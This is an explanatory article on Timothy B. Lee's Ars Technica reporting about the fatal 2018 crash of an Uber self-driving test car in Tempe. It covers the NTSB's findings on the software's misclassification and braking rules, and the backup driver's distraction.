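# Timothy B. Lee's Ars Technica coverage of the 2018 Uber self-driving fatality

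## The crash in Tempe and Lee's reports on it

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was 49. The car was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if needed. No self-driving car had killed a pedestrian before. Timothy B. Lee, then a reporter at the technology news site Ars Technica, covered the crash from the first week until the federal investigation was nearly over, twenty months later. Most of his articles were about the car's software and why it did not stop for a person crossing the road. This account of those articles relies on works that discuss them and on Lee's later writing.

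### The crash

The fullest record of the crash is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the US agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends safety measures but does not assign legal blame. According to its report, the crash happened at 9:58 on a Sunday evening on the northbound side of N. Mill Avenue, a divided road with a speed limit of 45 mph.

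The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90, a sport utility vehicle. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG), which built and tested the company's self-driving cars, had added its own automated driving system, made up of sensors, computers and software. The main sensors were eleven cameras, eight radars and one lidar unit on the roof. Lidar measures distance with its own laser light, so it works in the dark. The system could drive only on routes that Uber ATG had mapped beforehand. This route was an 11.2-mile loop that included downtown Tempe, and Uber ATG's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times. The car was on its second lap of the evening and had been driving itself for 19 minutes.

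In the driver's seat sat the backup driver, a 44-year-old employee whose job was to watch the road and take over when the system failed. (The NTSB's term is "vehicle operator".)

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the avenue from the central median towards the right-hand kerb. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet to the north. Brick paving on the median looked like a path leading to the road, although four signs told pedestrians not to cross there. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks. The car approached in the right lane at about 45 mph and hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. The car had been slowing for a planned right turn at the next junction, not for her.

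The NTSB found that Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Each time the system reclassified her, it stopped using her tracking history, the record of earlier positions that helps predict an object's path. When it registered an emergency, it held back hard braking for one second, a delay called action suppression. The Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking was disabled whenever Uber's system was driving. The backup driver was looking down towards her phone. The NTSB treated her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the decline in a person's attention while supervising a machine that usually works. It also faulted Uber ATG's safety culture, the shared values and practices that determine how an organisation manages risk.

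### Lee and his reports

*About Timothy B. Lee* lists a master's degree in computer science from Princeton and reporting jobs at the Washington Post, Vox.com and Ars Technica. Lee had followed self-driving cars since 2016, according to the introduction to *Self-Driving Cars*, an August 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. In the interview, he recalled how confident the industry was around the time of the crash. Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, had told California regulators that its safety drivers needed to take over only about once every 5,000 miles during 2016. In 2018 Waymo was ordering cars by the tens of thousands, and Lee thinks its managers sincerely believed that a nationwide taxi service was close, but it turned out to be much harder than they expected.

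After Ars Technica, Lee wrote Full Stack Economics, a newsletter about the economy. In 2023 he started another, Understanding AI, which is now his full-time work and had more than 390,000 subscribers by May 2026. Self-driving cars remain one of his main subjects, as Khan notes in *Tim Lee* when introducing a 2025 interview with him. Lee has also drawn on the subject in the wider argument about AI. *What the AI safety movement can learn from the self-driving industry* (Lee, 2024), subtitled "A productive safety debate needs to get specific," opens with a 2016 survey that asked whether a car may swerve into a wall to avoid a motorcyclist.

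At least six of his Ars Technica articles dealt with the Tempe crash. Each followed a public event within days.

| Headline | Month | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| "Video suggests huge problems with Uber's driverless car program" | March 2018 | Tempe police released video from the car on 21 March |
| "Police chief said Uber victim 'came from the shadows'—don't believe it" | March 2018 | The police chief's remarks of 19 March, set against the video |
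| "Report: Software bug led to death in Uber's self-driving crash" | May 2018 | The news site The Information published a story about the software on 7 May |
| "NTSB: Uber's sensors worked; its software utterly failed in fatal crash" | May 2018 | The NTSB issued its preliminary report on 24 May |
| "Police: Uber driver was streaming Hulu just before fatal self-driving crash" | June 2018 | Tempe police released their investigation file on 21 June |
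| "How terrible software design decisions led to Uber's deadly 2018 crash" | November 2019 | The NTSB released its evidence on 5 November |

The November 2019 release came two weeks before the NTSB adopted its final report and ran to more than 400 pages. Beene and Levin (2019) used it to report, in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018 Wasn’t Programmed to*, that Uber's software had no provision for jaywalkers, the point made in their headline. Lee's article on the design decisions was out by 7 November, when Gerwitz (2019) linked to it in a short blog post. Gerwitz blamed corporate politics, naive engineers, car culture and the government of Arizona as well as the software.

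### The police account and the video

Police at first largely excused the car. On 19 March Sylvia Moir, Tempe's police chief, told the San Francisco Chronicle that the collision would have been difficult to avoid whether a person or a computer was driving, because Herzberg "came from the shadows right into the roadway". Moir was partly repeating the backup driver, who had said it was "like a flash". The driver may well have been describing it honestly. The NTSB later established that she had been looking down for about five seconds and raised her eyes about one second before impact, so any pedestrian would have seemed to appear suddenly.

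Two days after Moir's interview, the police released footage from two cameras in the car, one facing the road and one facing the driver's seat. Kopytoff (2018) pointed out in *Video of Fatal Self-Driving Car Accident Shows Pedestrian’s Final Moments* that the footage did not match the chief's story that Herzberg had darted out. She was in the middle of the road when the car hit her, and the car neither swerved nor slowed. The layout of the avenue is even stronger evidence against the chief's story. The car was in the right lane and Herzberg had come from the median on the left, so she had already crossed two left-turn lanes that begin to form there, and then the left through lane.

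The claim about darkness was harder to dispel because the video seemed to support it. Herzberg comes into view, shoes first, only about two seconds before the collision, or roughly 130 feet at the car's speed. Anyone who assumed the footage showed what a driver would have seen could reasonably conclude that nobody would have stopped in time.

That conclusion had two problems. The first was that the car did not depend on visible light. In *Police release video of Uber fatal collision*, Stanford CIS reproduced the reactions of two law professors, Ryan Calo of the University of Washington and Bryant Walker Smith of the University of South Carolina. Both said that the car's sensors, including lidar, should have detected her whatever the camera showed. The NTSB's data later confirmed that the sensors did detect her.

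The other was that the camera made the street look darker than it was. In the days after the crash, other motorists filmed the same stretch at night, and the road looked considerably brighter in their videos. Lee's "came from the shadows" article was about these videos. Evans (2018), in *Self-driving cars can't be perfectly safe*, linked to it to support the statement that the road was not as dark as the police chief had claimed. Evans, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell who studies the ethics of self-driving cars, also argued that an attentive human driver would probably have avoided Herzberg. He wrote that even on a truly dark road, a driver doing 40 mph can avoid something 100 feet or more ahead. The lower end of that range is optimistic, because a car at 40 mph covers 100 feet in 1.7 seconds, which leaves little time to notice, react and brake.

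The NTSB's evidence makes a better case because the distances were much longer. At 10 p.m. on 22 March, the night after the video came out, Tempe police went back to the site. An officer of about Herzberg's height, in similar dark clothes, stood with a bicycle at points along her likely path while another officer drove the Volvo from the crash site towards the first at 5 mph. The driver reported seeing the other officer from 637 feet away. That figure overstates how far away a real driver would have seen Herzberg, since the officer was driving slowly and knew what to look for. But the case would hold even at a much shorter distance. The car's sensors first detected Herzberg when she was 350 feet ahead, and the NTSB found that nothing blocked the view between her and the driver's seat from then until impact.

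The investigators who visited the site at the same hour judged visibility there "considerably greater" than in the video, and attributed part of the difference to the camera's resolution and lens. Five of the six street lamps near the crash site were working when police arrived, and the investigators concluded that the lamps would have lit Herzberg's path well enough for the backup driver to see her. The NTSB's own preliminary report in May 2018 had been less firm, describing her as crossing in a section without direct lighting. The police chief had thought the crash hard to avoid, but by June 2018 his department was calling it "entirely avoidable".

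### The false-positive story

If the sensors worked and the street was lit, the software may have been at fault. Some engineers had suspected this from the start. Raj Rajkumar of Carnegie Mellon University told Bloomberg that the software for classifying objects might not have recognised a person standing on the median with a bicycle and bags, an unusual combination.

On 7 May 2018 The Information published an apparent explanation from inside Uber. According to Vision Systems Design's *Software reportedly at fault in Uber’s fatal self-driving accident*, two anonymous sources told the reporter, Amir Efrati, that the car had detected Herzberg but that its software had then classed her as a false positive, meaning a reported hazard that is not there or does not matter. Meyer (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn’t Prevent the Deadly Arizona*, identified the sources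 as Uber executives and described the fault as one of tuning. A self-driving car constantly meets things it should ignore, such as litter blowing across the road, and Uber had set its software to ignore too much.

Ars Technica drew a general lesson from the story, which Vision Systems Design summarised. If designers make the software very cautious, the ride is slow and jerky, because the car keeps braking for objects that pose no threat or do not exist. Making it less cautious keeps the ride smooth nearly all the time, but the car occasionally ignores something real. Because sensor data are never certain, designers have to choose how much evidence of a hazard the car needs before it brakes. Moving that threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only better perception reduces both.

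Needless braking is the less serious of the two errors, but it is also risky. In the eighteen months before the crash, Uber ATG recorded 37 other crashes and incidents with its cars in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the back of the test car. The figures do not show how many of those followed an unnecessary stop. Efrati attributed Uber's choice less to safety than to comfort and a deadline. Uber wanted a pleasant ride, he said, and was rushing to meet an internal goal of carrying customers around Phoenix by the end of the year with nobody behind the wheel. Uber would not discuss the details while the NTSB was investigating, but it told the news site TechCrunch that it had begun a "top-to-bottom safety review" and had hired Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chair, as an adviser.

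Lee described the problem in much the same way six years later. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he said that a car can be safe, at least away from freeways, if it slows down and stops whenever it is unsure, but that it would also cause traffic jams, infuriate other drivers and perhaps block a fire engine. The aim is to "never get in a crash, but also behave like a normal driver", and he doubted that any simple written standard could capture that balance. He was talking about the whole industry, so in his view Uber was not unusual in facing this trade-off.

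The NTSB's reconstruction supports only part of The Information's story. In the NTSB's account, the software kept tracking Herzberg until the crash, rather than detecting and then dismissing her, but misjudged what she was and where she was going. Worry about false positives did affect the outcome, but at a later stage. Uber ATG told investigators that it had introduced the one-second hold on braking because false alarms might otherwise trigger extreme manoeuvres. Ars Technica's May 2018 headline used the word "bug", which is a poor description of a deliberate choice. Its November 2019 headline used "design decisions" instead.

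## How the software misread Herzberg and why the car did not brake

Three days after the NTSB released its evidence, Peter Ladkin, a professor in Bielefeld, Germany, summarised Lee's November 2019 article for a mailing list of system-safety engineers. In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* (2019), Ladkin wrote that the article covered how Uber's software classified and tracked objects, why Uber had turned off Volvo's braking system, and why Uber's own system waited before braking. He was scathing about the tracking but more forgiving about the rest.

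### The last 5.6 seconds

The NTSB built its timeline from data Uber ATG supplied, including a playback of the sensor output. The system reported no sensor failures during the trip. The table lists the car's speed, how the software classified Herzberg and the path it predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
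| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left through lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
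| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Radar detected Herzberg first and estimated her speed. When lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object with no history and no known velocity. For the next 3.7 seconds, it predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel up the left lane alongside the car. Neither prediction put her in the car's path, so the software did not brake for her.

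At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her on the right. That would make sense for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right. By 1.2 seconds there was no longer room for the manoeuvre, and the system registered an emergency for the first time.

### Labels, goals and lost history

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history and its goal, meaning where objects of that type usually go. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, part of the evidence released in November 2019, gives the example of a vehicle in a traffic lane, whose goal would generally be to continue with the traffic in that lane. The method works for objects that the software has identified correctly and that behave as expected. Three design choices made it unreliable for other objects.

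Each time the software changed its label for Herzberg, it dropped her tracking history, so it predicted her path as though she had just appeared.

The software labeled unknown objects "other" and assigned them no goal. It treated them as static and disregarded them unless they were directly in the car's path. Each time it classified Herzberg as "other", its prediction left out her movement across the road.

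Finally, the software gave pedestrians no goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk.

Critics have focused on the history the software lost each time it changed Herzberg's label. In *Uber Self-Driving Crash* (2019), the blogger jefftk, who works at Google, a sister company of Waymo, argued that a system that had kept this history would have registered a large object crossing the street on a collision course, with plenty of time to stop. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024), which analyzes who is responsible for what in such systems, also links the failure to predict Herzberg's path to this loss of information.

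The timeline suggests that this is only part of the explanation. The software classified Herzberg as a bicycle from 2.6 until 1.5 seconds before impact, which gave it about a second of unbroken tracking. She was walking towards the car's lane the whole time, but the software still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. It seems to have given more weight to the assumption that bicycles follow the traffic than to the evidence of where she was going. The NTSB cautions that the real prediction process used many more factors than its table shows.

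The crosswalk rule got the most press attention, but its part in the crash is less clear. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross mid-block if it had recognised the person consistently and measured their direction of travel. Since it never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, none of the predictions in the table came from the pedestrian rules. In one passage, the NTSB blames the missing crosswalk for the failure to recognise her, but in its analysis it treats the missing label and the missing goal as separate problems and adds that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system. The analysis is more convincing, because a rule about where pedestrians go should not prevent software from recognising one.

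Ladkin read Lee's article slightly differently. He understood that Uber had no category for a pedestrian away from a crossing, and found this hard to believe, since pedestrians are among the best-known vulnerable road users. The software did have a category for such pedestrians, but it had no goal for them. His main criticism still applies. He thought that competent hazard identification, in which engineers work through what could go wrong with a design, would have exposed both the poor categories and the discarded history. A Marquette Law School post, *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunctions May Not Be So Complicated After All*, also calls the programming missteps obvious. That seems fair for the rules about history and goals, because an engineer can tell from the design what happens when a label changes. Recognising a person pushing a bicycle at night is a difficult perception problem.

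Other engineers on the mailing list questioned whether the car needed to classify obstacles at all. In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, Driscoll (2019), who worked at Honeywell, proposed just two classes: things the car must not hit, and things light enough not to matter, such as blown snow or plastic bags. In the same thread, Bishop (2019), chief scientist at the safety consultancy Adelard, pointed out that classification is very hard to get right every time and that an error can kill. He preferred that the car project each object's position from its current speed and react whenever a collision was possible. Another member objected that a car needs to know what something is to predict its next move.

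Bishop's method would probably have worked in Herzberg's case, because she kept moving towards the car's lane. But many people walk towards a kerb and then stop, and a car that braked for all of them would be hard to use. A reasonable compromise is to predict a path from observed movement and use the label to refine it, without discarding the record of that movement when the label changes. Uber adopted something close to this after the crash.

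### The one-second wait and the braking limits

Uber's software defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², about 0.71 times the acceleration of gravity, or a jerk above 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, so at the 5 m/s³ limit, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².

An emergency triggered the one-second action suppression, which gave the system time to check the hazard and look for another path, or the backup driver time to take over. The system did not alert the driver when the second began. If the danger remained afterwards, the system calculated whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began slowing the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

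Together, these rules left almost no role for hard braking in a real emergency. By definition, the permitted braking was already insufficient when the emergency began. A second later, a car travelling at 43 mph is about 19 metres closer to the hazard. Braking within the limits could then prevent a collision only if the hazard had moved away, had never existed, or could be avoided by another path. If a person stayed in front of the car, the system depended entirely on the backup driver.

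In Herzberg's case, the one-second delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The alert sounded and the system planned a gradual slowdown, but the data do not show whether that slowdown began before the backup driver took the wheel.

How much difference could braking have made? The following estimates are the author's own calculation from the speeds in the NTSB's table. When the system registered the emergency, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s, and was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. The constant deceleration needed to stop in that distance is the speed squared divided by twice the distance:

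19.3² ÷ (2 × 22.3) ≈ 8.4 m/s²

That was above Uber's cap but within the car's ability. Tempe police determined that the Volvo could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s². At that rate it would have stopped in just under 21 metres, but only if the brakes had reached full force immediately. The technology site Hackaday, using the NTSB's preliminary figures in 2018, similarly judged a stop in 25 metres "just doable" on a dry road with good tyres.

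The next estimates keep Uber's cap of 7 m/s² but remove the one-second wait.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 7 m/s² at once | about 17 mph |
| Building up to 7 m/s² at 20 m/s³, the jerk limit Uber adopted later | about 23 mph |
| Building up towards 7 m/s² at 5 m/s³, the jerk limit then in force | about 35 mph |
| What happened | 39 mph |

These figures assume that braking builds up from zero. Since the car was already slowing gently for its turn, the two jerk-limited results could be closer to 22 and 30 mph. A slower car would also have arrived slightly later, giving Herzberg a little more time to get out of its way.

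Removing the one-second wait alone would have helped only modestly, because with the old jerk limit the car would still have hit Herzberg before its braking reached the cap. An earlier correct prediction would have helped much more. The car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph within its original limits, and it was about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact. If the software had predicted at that point that the "bicycle" would cross, the car could have stopped in time within those limits.

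Ladkin partly accepted the case for action suppression as a guard against false alarms. He agreed that frequent needless braking would cause rear-end collisions, but he thought it was a poor excuse that engineers might not want to jolt their chief executive on a test ride. He also wrote that emergency braking began a fifth of a second before impact. This overstates Uber's braking, because the system had planned only the gradual slowdown. According to jefftk, a system with so many false alarms that it needed such a delay was not ready for public roads. He also objected to the decision not to brake when a crash was unavoidable, since people are far more likely to survive a slower crash.

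The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable in a system still under development, but found that ruling out hard braking when a crash was unavoidable had made testing more dangerous. This is a good distinction, because false alarms may justify a moment's check but don't explain why the car should not brake hard once the check has confirmed the danger.

### Two kinds of "disabled" braking

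Many accounts of the crash say that Uber had disabled emergency braking. This conflates the limits in Uber's own software with Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018 briefly described the limits on both Volvo's and Uber's emergency braking. It listed Volvo's functions as disabled whenever the car was driving itself. Separately, it reported Uber's statement that emergency braking manoeuvres were "not enabled" under computer control, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Fortune (2018) wrote only that the car's automatic braking system was disabled. Automotive Fleet, a trade publication, gave Uber's reason for limiting its own software as the reason for switching off Volvo's system.

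The confusion has lasted. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a comparative legal study, lists among the NTSB's findings that Uber had disabled its own emergency braking to minimise clashes with human intervention. According to the NTSB's final report, Uber's reason was false alarms. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI safety, still says only that "emergency braking was disabled".

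The NTSB's final report, published in 2019, put first detection at 5.6 seconds before impact instead of about 6, recognition of the emergency at 1.2 seconds instead of 1.3, and the threshold for emergency braking at 7 m/s² instead of 6.5. It described a one-second wait, conditional braking and a very late alert, whereas the preliminary report had described a system that could not brake in an emergency or alert the driver. Most importantly, it explained that the software discarded the tracking history each time it changed an object's label. The 2018 report had mentioned only changing labels and "varying expectations of future travel path", so a reader could easily conclude that the car had recognised the danger and that Uber had prevented it from braking. The final report shows that the software had been making wrong predictions for more than four seconds before it recognised any danger.

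Volvo and Uber ATG both told the NTSB that Volvo's system was switched off because it could not safely run alongside Uber's. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each might misinterpret the other's signals, and the brake module had no way to prioritize one system's commands if both sent them. According to Streetsblog USA (2019), Uber officials also said that the car was originally designed for a human driver and that Uber could not at the time build its own system on top of Volvo's automatic braking.

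Ladkin was least critical of Uber on this point. Two safety systems running at once can interact in dangerous ways, and analysing every combination is an enormous task. But he thought Uber should have used different radar frequencies. Brad Templeton, a commentator on self-driving cars, made a related argument in a November 2018 comment on *Uber declares itself devoted to safety*. If a factory system brakes for something that is not there, the main system cannot undo it. He preferred a separate emergency braking system, simpler than Uber's main software and independent of both it and Volvo's system.

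Claims Journal (2018) reported that David Zuby, chief research officer of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, thought Volvo's system would have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Volvo then simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

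Volvo's simulated system did better because it braked promptly and hard, not because it detected Herzberg unusually early. It identified her as a collision risk at 50 metres, less than half the distance at which Uber's radar first detected her, and began braking only 0.2 seconds before the point when Uber's system recognised the emergency.

The simulation probably shows Volvo's system at its best. Volvo was testing its own product, assumed ideal sensor operation, and modeled Herzberg as walking in a straight line at constant speed. The simulated slowdown from nearly 44 mph to below 10, a drop of more than 33 mph, is also hard to reconcile with the NTSB's description of the system, which could cut the car's speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist.

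Independent tests support a more cautious conclusion, that Volvo's system would very likely have reduced the force of the impact and might have prevented it. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the Tempe car's speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology could avoid a crossing adult at up to 37 mph, somewhat below the speed in Tempe.

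### What Uber changed

Uber published safety reports in November 2018. The Los Angeles Times article *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian* (2018) reports that one internal recommendation was to improve "the overall software system design", and that engineers had worked on shortening the delay between observing something and acting on it. By the time Uber ATG resumed testing on public roads that December, it had changed each of the rules described above. The software now kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Engineers had shortened action suppression in stages and then removed it. The system could brake hard even when it could not prevent a crash, and the jerk limit had risen to 20 m/s³.

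Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking now also stayed on. Uber ATG had moved its radars to another frequency, as Ladkin would later suggest, and had worked with Volvo on rules for which system would control the brakes. The obstacles that had kept Volvo's system off were real, but the companies overcame them within nine months of the crash.

At the NTSB's request, Uber ATG ran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018 to see what difference the changes would have made. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that the new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross. It would have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact and avoided her. By the same calculation as before, a steady deceleration of less than 3 m/s² from that point would have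 been enough, so the emergency rules would not have applied.

The result is plausible, but Uber was testing its software on a crash it had already studied for months. The September version also contained other improvements, so the simulation cannot show which change produced the result. It also does not show whether Uber could have dropped action suppression earlier. Uber ATG reported no increase in false alarms without it, but by then the company was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

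## The backup driver and the question of blame

Uber's braking rules left the worst emergencies to the backup driver. Rafaela Vasquez, who had worked for Uber ATG since June 2017, was the driver on the night of the crash. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and she was the only person Arizona prosecutors charged.

### The job

According to the NTSB, a backup driver had to watch both the road and the automated driving system, and take control in an emergency. Uber ATG told its drivers to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. They also had to log unusual events on a tablet in the middle of the dashboard, which accepted only one- or two-touch entries while the car was moving. Uber banned phone use at the wheel.

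Drivers also had to judge when to take over. Uber expected them to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software mislabelled something. In 2018 Popular Science's *The role of humans in self-driving cars is even more complicated* looked at Uber's training schedule and found it somewhat unclear when a driver was supposed to take over. A driver who saw a pedestrian ahead had to guess whether the car was about to respond, and waiting to find out used up braking time. Jaywalkers were a familiar hazard, since Uber's training included motorised dummies on a closed course and Vasquez told investigators that she routinely met jaywalkers on the road.

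Two people used to work in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while an "event tagger" in the passenger seat followed the system on a laptop and took notes. Uber ATG merged the two jobs in September and October 2017. It told the NTSB that the tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person, and that the change allowed it to run more cars. An Uber spokesman said the second person had been there for data work, not safety.

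Former employees gave a different account to Lauren Smiley, who interviewed them and Vasquez for a 2022 Wired article. Nieman Storyboard's *Reconstructing a murky maze of blame* reprints the article with her notes. In the two-person cars, the driver called out each cyclist, pedestrian or sign, and the tagger confirmed that the system had detected it. Whatever Uber intended, this routine gave the driver a reason to keep looking at the road, and a tagger would soon have noticed if the calls stopped. Some staff heard that the real aim of switching to solo drivers was to spread labour costs over more miles, which Uber denies. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the drivers, said that solo driving was normally for more mature software and that the change made his colleagues "very uneasy".

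### Where Vasquez was looking

A camera facing the driver's seat recorded the whole trip. Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for nearly 11 of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, or 34 percent of the time. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap before the crash on the same stretch of Mill Avenue. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The last of these glances lasted five seconds and ended just before impact, and the car travelled more than 300 feet during it. Tempe police separately counted more than 200 glances in 22 minutes, according to KJZZ's *Police Report Faults Back-Up Driver In Deadly Autonomous Uber Crash* (2018).

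Before setting off, Vasquez put a phone in the console, out of the camera's view. Records that police obtained from the video service Hulu showed that her account streamed *The Voice*, a television talent show, from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the entire trip. Lee's June 2018 headline used the word "streaming". Her lawyers later accepted that the show was streaming, but they dispute that she was watching it.

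Her account of the evening changed between her interview with the NTSB and her lawyers' court filing three years later.

| | NTSB interview, April 2018 | Court filing, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal phone | In her purse | On the passenger seat, playing *The Voice* |
| Work phone | On the passenger seat | In the console, by her right knee |
| What she was looking at | Uber's tablet | Work messages on Slack |

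Uber's data undercut the first version, because the tablet showed no alerts before the crash and Vasquez had not touched it for 19 minutes. Her lawyers say the video supports the second. They say the phone she puts in the console has the black case of her work phone, which did not have Hulu, and that after the crash she reaches towards the passenger seat for her personal phone to call 911. They add that Uber allowed drivers to listen to programmes.

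There are reasons to doubt Vasquez's explanation about Slack. It appeared only after the Hulu records became public, and several former employees told Smiley that solo drivers were supposed to check Slack on breaks or when parked. Vasquez's lawyers claim that Uber required drivers to monitor it constantly. In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, Kratter and Morrison go further and write that she was "doing exactly what her employer had instructed her to do". Even if Uber did require constant monitoring, that is hard to accept, because its first instruction was to watch the road.

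The streaming records show what was playing but not who was watching, so they cannot settle the dispute. Whether Vasquez was watching television or reading a message from work makes little difference to how the crash happened, since she was looking down either way. It matters more for blame, because reading a work message is easier to excuse.

### How long an attentive driver would have had

The police sight test described earlier showed that the street was bright enough to see a pedestrian, but it did not measure how soon an unsuspecting driver would react. At 5 mph, the officer took almost a minute and a half to cover the 637 feet, which Vasquez's car would have covered in under ten seconds.

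The NTSB based its estimate on the shape of the road instead. When radar first detected Herzberg, the car was coming out of a curve beneath a freeway overpass. Drivers in a curve do not usually look beyond their own lane, so even an attentive one might have missed her. The road straightened 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was 243 feet away and Herzberg was entering the left through lane, well within a driver's normal view. The NTSB calculated that maximum braking within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped the car in time. Because a driver might have seen her sooner, the NTSB estimated that an attentive one would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start to respond.

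The 1.9-second figure may be slightly low. It roughly matches the time left before impact minus the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, but a car braking steadily to a halt covers only half as much ground in that time as one that keeps its speed. At 44.8 mph and the 0.92 g of braking that police measured, the car would have stopped in about 73 feet, leaving 170 feet, or 2.6 seconds, for the driver to react.

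Marc Green, a human-factors specialist who has worked as an expert witness, argues in *Death By Uber 4* that many or most ordinary drivers would have hit Herzberg, who wore dark clothes, approached from the side and crossed where drivers don't expect pedestrians. He thinks a person supervising automation would have done even worse. *Death By Uber 3* cites a 2009 simulator study by Merat and Jamson in which another vehicle approached from the left and entered the participant's lane three seconds later. People driving for themselves took about 0.9 seconds to respond, and people supervising an automated car took about 2.4.

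Even the slower time does not support Green's conclusion that Vasquez's looking away "had no effect on the outcome". If she had taken 2.4 seconds to brake fully after the road straightened, the car would have stopped about 12 feet short of Herzberg. If she had taken half a second longer, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 24 mph instead of 39, unless its slowing had given Herzberg time to walk clear. These estimates assume full braking at once, and people may well react more slowly to a dim figure at night than to a vehicle in a simulator. But Green concedes that the odds of avoiding the crash would have been higher had Vasquez been watching the road. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. That finding fits the evidence better than either Green's conclusion or the police's description of the crash as "entirely avoidable".

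### Seventy-three laps

Green is more persuasive when he argues that Uber gave Vasquez a task that people predictably fail at. The NTSB agrees that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse at it as the automation improves. It counted 73 runs Vasquez made on the route in self-driving mode. Green counts the crash as the 73rd, which leaves 72 earlier runs. Each run without a crash was evidence to her that she could safely look away.

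Green describes a 2020 experiment by Fu and colleagues that shows the effect. Participants supervised a simulated car that was supposed to brake for pedestrians. In the first set of trials, the car failed to brake for some of them, and the participants stayed alert and braked in time. In the second set, the car braked for every pedestrian until the last trial, when it failed to brake and most participants' cars hit the pedestrian.

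Other Uber drivers had lapses too. Adam Caplinger, who tested cars in Pittsburgh, reported himself for taking a photo at a red light on his first day working alone. Managers then showed him video of himself still typing after the car had started moving, which he did not remember doing.

Automation complacency explains less of what Vasquez did. Her Hulu account was streaming before the car reached public roads, and the 26.5-second look came only about a quarter of an hour into the drive. The NTSB called that look "deliberate engagement in visual distraction". Boredom that night is unlikely to be the whole reason, although months of safe laps may explain why she thought the risk was small. Some colleagues had little sympathy. Flavio Beltran, whom Uber had fired for taking a photo while supervising a car, told Smiley that Vasquez's conduct was "going above and beyond not doing your job".

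Green rejects the term "automation complacency" as circular, arguing that investigators infer the mental state from the crash and then use it to explain the crash. The objection would be fair if the crash were the only evidence, but the camera recorded Vasquez's inattention for half an hour beforehand, and in experiments like Fu's, researchers vary the machine's reliability and measure what people do.

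He also blames Uber for giving her no useful warning, since the only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Earlier in the trip, when the system sounded an alert because it was disengaging, Vasquez took control 3 seconds later. At that pace she would have needed a warning about 4 seconds before impact to stop in time, when the software did not yet recognise any danger. Green suggests that the car should have alerted her when it could not identify the object ahead. That might have worked, but a driver who heard an alert for every unidentified object would probably have learned to ignore it. Uber expected the driver to spot hazards without help, so the lack of an earlier alert does not excuse Vasquez, but the plan depended on attention that people cannot reliably sustain.

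In a statement attached to the report, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, attributed Vasquez's phone use to complacency after 73 successful trips. He also called Uber ATG's managers complacent. They had removed the second person when testing seemed to be going well.

### The criminal cases and the probable cause

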